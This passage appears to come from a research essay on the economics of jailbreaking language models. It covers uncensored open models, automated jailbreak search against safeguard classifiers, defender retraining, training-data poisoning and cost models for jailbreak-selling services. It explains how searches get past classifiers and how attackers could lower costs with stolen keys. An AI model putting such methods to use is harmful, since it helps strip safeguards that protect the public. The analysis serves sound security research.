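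About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies of others, so the total exaggerates their variety, as a count of malware files does. Downloads are also a poor guide to criminal demand, because the most popular model, with more than 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose one that never had content filters. Only 413 of the models were advertised as having skills for cyberattacks, while 3,446 were advertised for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play.

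Removing safeguards takes little skill because a few programmers have written scripts that anyone can use for free. Lin and colleagues found 548 models whose makers had edited out the tendency to refuse without retraining the model. Of these makers, 180 named the script they used, and only six different scripts appeared among them. The original models that the researchers tested answered about 13 percent of harmful prompts, and the edited versions answered 68 percent.

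Free models also make it harder to sell jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models among 16,106 from three underground forums. Twenty promoted products, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a local substitute for paid services such as WormGPT. The researchers searched for models by name, so they would have missed sellers who hid which model they used.

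Forum users said that offline models were slower and far less capable than hosted ones and needed expensive hardware. One erotic role-play service that ran on uncensored open models charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month and reserved stronger models, including GPT-4o, for its more expensive plans. This suggests that customers will pay extra for a better model, although those plans also included other features. A criminal whose task is too hard for an open model still needs a jailbreak for a hosted one.

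### What developers can see

A developer can observe misuse that never reaches a forum, but only on its own service. Google does not see what people ask Claude, and neither Google nor Anthropic sees what people ask a model running on their own computers. Reports from OpenAI and Microsoft have the same limitation.

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that attackers were moving to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which Google believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that had no patch. Hughes and colleagues also discuss a report in which Anthropic described spies using a coding assistant to run ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. They cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of these attempts failed, and warn that security companies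 have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats.

These reports could be right about skilled attackers even if Hughes and colleagues are right about ordinary forum users. Using a model in an attack is also different from automating jailbreaks. Many tasks, such as fixing a program or translating a message, look harmless and need no jailbreak.

### Whether criminals automate the search

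None of this is evidence that criminals run automated searches like PAIR or FAR.AI's. In the posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, people copied jailbreaks or coaxed chatbots by hand. One user compared it to social engineering, which means manipulating people. The researchers found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting. Storm-2139's program came closest to an automated search because it reported which prompts had failed, but Microsoft describes no software that used those reports to write the next prompt.

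Criminals might be running automated searches for jailbreaks in private. The forums in the study are open to anyone, and a group with a working search would have good reason to keep it secret, because publicity would help the developer block its jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods normally lead to a visible trade in tools and services. That is a good argument that there was no mass market before mid-2026, but a weaker argument that no skilled groups were doing this. A developer might notice a large search, but an attacker who spread the queries over many stolen keys would be harder to identify, and the developer would not see one who searched on his own copy of an open model until he used the finished prompts.

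Low demand is at least as plausible an explanation. According to Hughes and colleagues, most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts and needs little new code. People who want forbidden answers can try free prompts or an uncensored model before paying for an automated search.

Sellers could probably afford to run a search for jailbreaks. FAR.AI spent $58 for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5, less than a month's subscription to WormGPT cost in 2023. Building the software could be a bigger obstacle. If it cost $50,000, the hypothetical figure used earlier for FAR.AI's toolkit, a seller charging WormGPT's price would need more than 400 monthly subscriptions to recover the money, and customers often expect jailbreaks for free.

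## The argument that automation erases the difference

Criminals may not yet automate the search for jailbreaks, but if they did, fresh attacks might become so cheap that nobody would bother to copy old ones. The strongest case for expecting this has five premises:

1. Once someone has built a generator, no skilled person has to work on each new attack.
2. Each attack that works is cheap.
3. When a defender blocks one attack, the generator's other attacks still work.
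4. Failed attempts cost the attacker little.
5. Defenders cannot automate as fast as attackers.

Copying a jailbreak that still works costs only u, the expense of using it, while a fresh one costs u plus the cost of searching for it. The conclusion that a fresh attack costs no more than a copied one is therefore too strong if taken literally. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the search costs too little to affect what attackers do.

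Hagendorff and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They claim to "collapse the traditional cost curve of red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it), and write that jailbreaking is becoming a "scalable, commodity capability". The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* calls attacks by autonomous models a "critical paradigm shift", based partly on the same experiments. Those experiments measured how often attacks succeeded but not what happened after a developer responded. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) claims that defenders are slow, saying that new jailbreak variants emerge almost daily while defences remain "largely static". Carlini and colleagues' view that criminals lose little from failed attacks supports the fourth premise, though they were writing about attacks on people.

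Nobody seems to have rebutted the argument as a whole, but several groups have results that bear on parts of it.

### Skilled work and the price of success

Automation removes the skilled person from each attack, but someone still has to build the generator, and that is harder than it looks. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiments, the attacker models mostly used the kinds of persuasion suggested in their instructions and showed little creativity. Davies and colleagues, whose automated search defeated Anthropic's classifiers, watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild the search from the published paper. The engineers would have needed substantial further research, because the paper leaves out important details. Davies and colleagues had reason to welcome this result, since it helped justify publishing, but it fits with the months they spent on the work.

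The builder may also have to rework the generator when the defence changes. Nasr and colleagues had to adapt their attacks to each of the 12 defences they broke. If a developer retrains the same classifier, an attacker may only have to run his software again, but a new kind of safeguard may force him to rewrite it. He then incurs part of G, the cost of building the generator, again.

Whether a working attack is cheap depends on the target. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for $58 each on one model and none on two others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed five hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. At $50 an hour, that is a rise from about $8 to $350. A government announcement,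 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a roughly 40-fold increase, which is probably the same measurement.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the time is rising only for certain models and kinds of request, and that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, not to more intelligent models. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Panfilov and colleagues found a closer link between exam scores and resistance. The findings may differ because a separate classifier can protect a model regardless of its exam score.

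A working jailbreak may also need more than one query per answer. With the text that Davies and colleagues' search had found, Claude Sonnet 4.5's non-empty answers scored an average of 25.5 percent on a list of technical details. Simple follow-up methods, such as asking again, raised the average to 68 percent. Those extra queries count toward u because the attacker needs them whether the jailbreak is new or copied.

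### What attacks from one generator have in common

Viruses built with the Mutation Engine looked different but shared features that a scanner could detect, and Judo could reconstruct a spam template from messages generated from it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender could do something similar with jailbreaks.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies. In two of them, PAIR and Crescendo, an attacker model writes the prompts. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write variants that kept the example's style but asked for something else harmful. Peng and colleagues retrained a safeguard classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refused harmless prompts about as often as before.

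Averaged over three target models, retraining cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6 percent, and that of altered versions by 93.6 percent. The altered PAIR attacks, for example, translated some words, misspelled sensitive ones and added random characters. In the earlier formulas, p fell more than 240-fold for the unaltered attacks and more than 15-fold for the altered ones. An attacker who had needed ten candidates per success would now need at least 2,400, or at least 150 if he altered them.

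Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on the single examples alone, repeated many times, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded. When they made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, about 1.3 percent did. Peng and colleagues also had a model write text-matching rules, the nearest equivalent to an antivirus signature. These rules worked well against the original strategies, but their effectiveness fell much more than the retrained classifier's against altered ones.

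So attacks from one generator can share features that a classifier learns from very little evidence. But the altered attacks in this test only simulated an attacker's response. No attacker kept probing the retrained classifier to find what it missed.

Nasr and colleagues ran that kind of test a year later, and the defenses did much worse. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had let through 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded against it 96 percent of the time. The search also beat three of four filters more than 90 percent of the time, though it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt as well as a yes or no. The developer of a hosted model can withhold that score from an attacker.

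These attacks also had features in common. When one of Nasr and colleagues' attacker models targeted models trained on known attacks, most of its attempts imitated instructions from the system. Hagendorff and colleagues found flattery or attempts to build rapport in about 85 percent of cases, an educational or research setting in 69 percent, and a hypothetical situation in 66 percent. A classifier could easily learn to recognise all of these features, but they also appear in harmless requests, such as students' educational questions and novelists' hypothetical ones. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the filters could not catch many of the successful attacks without raising many more false alarms on harmless text. Antivirus vendors also raised false alarms when they flagged every packed file.

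Blocking one prompt therefore leaves the generator's other prompts working, while retraining on the technique can stop most of them at once. The attacker can then search again. Knowing how much effort the second search takes compared with the first would settle this part of the argument, but neither experiment measured this over repeated rounds.

### How quickly defenders can retrain

A defender who never retrains is poorly protected against new techniques. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used open classifier, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts and 300 versions of them disguised with techniques missing from the classifier's training. It blocked 72 percent of the plain prompts and substantially fewer of the disguised ones.

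But defenders can automate retraining, and at least one company has. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that sells a safeguard classifier. Staff used to collect examples of each new threat, label them and retrain the classifier by hand, which took from a few days to a couple of weeks. They could handle three or four new threats a month.

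In the new system, staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, check them, and give more weight to the kind of mistake the current classifier makes. The system retrains the classifier, tests it and decides whether it needs more work. A round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over, about twice the old rate.

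These are a vendor's results for its own product, and some of the threats were new subjects, such as gambling, rather than new jailbreaks. They are still strong evidence against the claim that defenders cannot automate. However, the system does not automate the discovery of new jailbreak techniques. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of these unreliable, so staff gather them from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Staff may take much longer to learn of a technique that its inventor keeps private.

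That delay could matter more than the retraining time. Suppose an attacker spends $330 to find a jailbreak and then uses it once a minute. If the developer notices at once and needs 24 hours to retrain, the attacker gets 1,440 answers, and the search adds 23 cents to the cost of each. If the developer takes a month to notice, the attacker gets more than 44,000 answers, and the search adds less than a cent to each.

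Defenders can also train against an attacker model before criminals use one. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when the search for attacks ran inside the training process. *DARWIN* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, continuously training a classifier on the output of an attacker model that keeps evolving. The classifier caught an average of 95.0 percent of unsafe text across nine sets of tests, better than every rival in the comparison. But if each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the attacker would need only 20 attempts on average to succeed. Fixed tests also don't measure how the classifier would do against someone who searched for its particular weaknesses.

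Automatic retraining can let attackers influence what a classifier learns. *Rapid Poison* (2026) considers an attacker who submits doctored jailbreaks to a defender that uses Peng and colleagues' method. The defender's language model imitates them, and the classifier trains on the imitations. Having staff confirm each threat, as Sangfor does, might catch some of the doctored examples, but they still have to work as jailbreaks, so they could look genuine.

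### Failing where the developer can see

A malware author can test in private because antivirus companies have to install their products on customers' machines, which lets anyone obtain a copy, including the operator of a private scanner. The developer of a hosted model keeps its classifier on its own servers, so an attacker can test against it only by sending queries that the developer can read, count and use for training.

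An attacker can practise on an open-weight model, but this replaces only some of the testing on the target. Some of the prompts that Chao and colleagues developed on the open model Vicuna also worked on GPT-4, but none worked on Claude 2.1. Those prompts had to overcome refusals that developers had trained into the models. Separate classifiers seem harder to practise for. Davies and colleagues know of no universal jailbreak for biological misuse that was developed on a substitute and worked against Anthropic's classifiers or GPT-5's input filter. Groups that succeeded in private would have little reason to say so, but both systems had been tested a great deal in public.

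Testing on a substitute can also make the real target look easier to attack than it is. Davies and colleagues first tried their search on a simple classifier made by prompting a small OpenAI model. The search took 25,000 to 30,000 queries there, but later took 660,000 against Anthropic's classifiers.

The search was bound to attract attention, because its only feedback on each query was whether the classifier had flagged it. If every version of an attack got a query past the classifier, or none did, that query could not be used to tell which version was better. The search therefore favoured queries that some versions got past the classifier and others did not, which meant it had to keep triggering flags.

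The earlier formulas can include the price of those flags. Let h be the share of attempts that the classifier flags, k the number of flags an account survives, and A the cost of replacing the account. Each attempt then has an average exposure cost of h × A/k, and a generated attack costs

G/N + (g + h × A/k)/p + u

per success. If the search produces a reusable jailbreak instead, its cost takes the place of F, the price of skilled work:

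F = Q × (c + h × A/k)

Q is the number of queries in the search and c is the model fee per query. As before, the attacker divides F by L, the number of successful uses before the developer blocks the jailbreak.

Davies and colleagues spent $330 on 660,000 queries, or a twentieth of a cent each. They had no exposure cost because their accounts were safe from bans. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary attacker ran the same search, the classifier flagged half of his queries, and each account cost $1 and was banned at its tenth flag. He would collect 330,000 flags and lose 33,000 accounts. The accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times the model fees, for a total of $33,330.

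A thousand answers would cost the attacker more than $33 million if he searched for a new jailbreak each time, but about $33,000 if he found one and reused it. So although the search is fully automatic, he has good reason to protect the jailbreak it finds and copy it. A new attack again costs much more than a copied one, but the expense is now accounts instead of skilled labour.

### When the difference disappears

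The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes only what its first column describes and keeps the example's other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Accounts lost | Cost of accounts | Whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | $33,000 | $33,330 |
| An account costs $20 and survives one flag | 330,000 | $6,600,000 | $6,600,330 |
| The classifier flags 5 percent of queries | 3,300 | $3,300 | $3,630 |
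| An account survives 1,000 flags | 330 | $330 | $660 |
| An account costs one cent | 33,000 | $330 | $660 |
| The search takes 6,600 queries | 330 | $330 | $333 |
| The attacker has his own copy of the classifier | 0 | $0 | $330 |

The last row assumes that running the copy costs as much as the model fees did. Even then, a fresh jailbreak costs $330, while one that works a thousand times costs 33 cents per use. Removing the exposure cost makes the difference a hundred times smaller but doesn't erase it.

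Automation erases the difference only if the search for a new jailbreak is short. Suppose the search takes 660 queries and an account survives 1,000 flags. Fees and accounts then cost 66 cents in total. If the attacker spends another $50 using the answer, a new jailbreak raises his total cost by little more than 1 percent, so he has no reason to save old ones.

The difference also disappears if the developer blocks every jailbreak after a single use. L is then one, and each answer costs $33,330 whether the attack is fresh or reusable. The costs are equal because the developer has made both kinds of attack expensive, whereas according to the argument, automation would make both cheap.

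The table leaves out some obstacles to the attacker. A developer may notice thousands of new accounts that behave alike and close them together, long before each has collected ten flags. It may also retrain its system on the attack before the attack is finished. An attacker would have to send almost eight queries per second to complete 660,000 within the 24 hours that Sangfor's system needs for an update. Davies and colleagues expect good defences will have to look for such patterns across many queries, because judging each query separately is unlikely to stop their method.

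Attackers can also reduce these costs. An attacker with many stolen keys, like those Storm-2139 used, might come close to the table's one-cent row. The price of stolen keys, and how many times a key can be flagged before it stops working, would therefore be more useful for judging the threat than another success rate.

### One answer, weak targets and generators for hire

A person who needs only one answer gains nothing from reusing a jailbreak. Unless he can copy someone else's, he has to do the whole search himself, and he has what he wants before the developer can retrain. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work better when doing harm takes a long series of exchanges, and warn that it may be inadequate when a single answer could cause great damage.

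A skilled person may be cheaper than software because he needs far fewer queries. Suppose an expert takes seven hours, the longest time Davies reports, at $50 an hour, and sends one message a minute. Under the same assumptions about flags and accounts, the labour costs $350 and the 420 messages use up 21 accounts, for a total of $371. The automated search costs about 90 times as much. But AISI's testers are unusually good, and the public contest against Anthropic's classifiers took 3,700 hours to produce one fully universal jailbreak. At these prices, the person is cheaper only if the job takes less than about 630 hours. Exposure cost can therefore preserve a market for bespoke work even after someone has automated the attack.

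The argument is mostly right for weakly defended models. FAR.AI's random search sent Grok 4.5 about 635 first-stage requests for each universal jailbreak it found. On the same assumptions, that would use up 32 accounts and raise the price of each jailbreak from $58 to $90. Reusing a jailbreak would still save money, but many attackers could afford a new one whenever they needed it.

An attacker with an open-weight model has a private copy of the target and can test jailbreaks without exposing them. Davies reports that such models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. But a generator is least useful against these models, because an old jailbreak keeps working on a downloaded copy.

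A generator sold as a service could bring cheap fresh attacks to people who could never build a generator themselves. The seller would spread G over all his customers, as a crypter seller does. But if he ran a separate search for each customer, each would have to pay $33,330. If 100 customers shared one jailbreak, the search would cost each of them $333, but any of them could expose the jailbreak by using it carelessly. The developer could also buy a subscription, as investigators did with private scanners, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one example might be enough to block most of the service's other jailbreaks.

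A jailbreak seller who offered the kind of guarantee crypter sellers do would have to replace each jailbreak as soon as it failed. If the developer retrained every day and each new search started from scratch, thirty searches a month would cost the seller about $1 million, which would take 1,000 customers paying $1,000 each. If the seller had a copy of the classifier and could search in private, the same searches would cost $9,900, which 100 customers could cover at $99 each, less than WormGPT charged in 2023.
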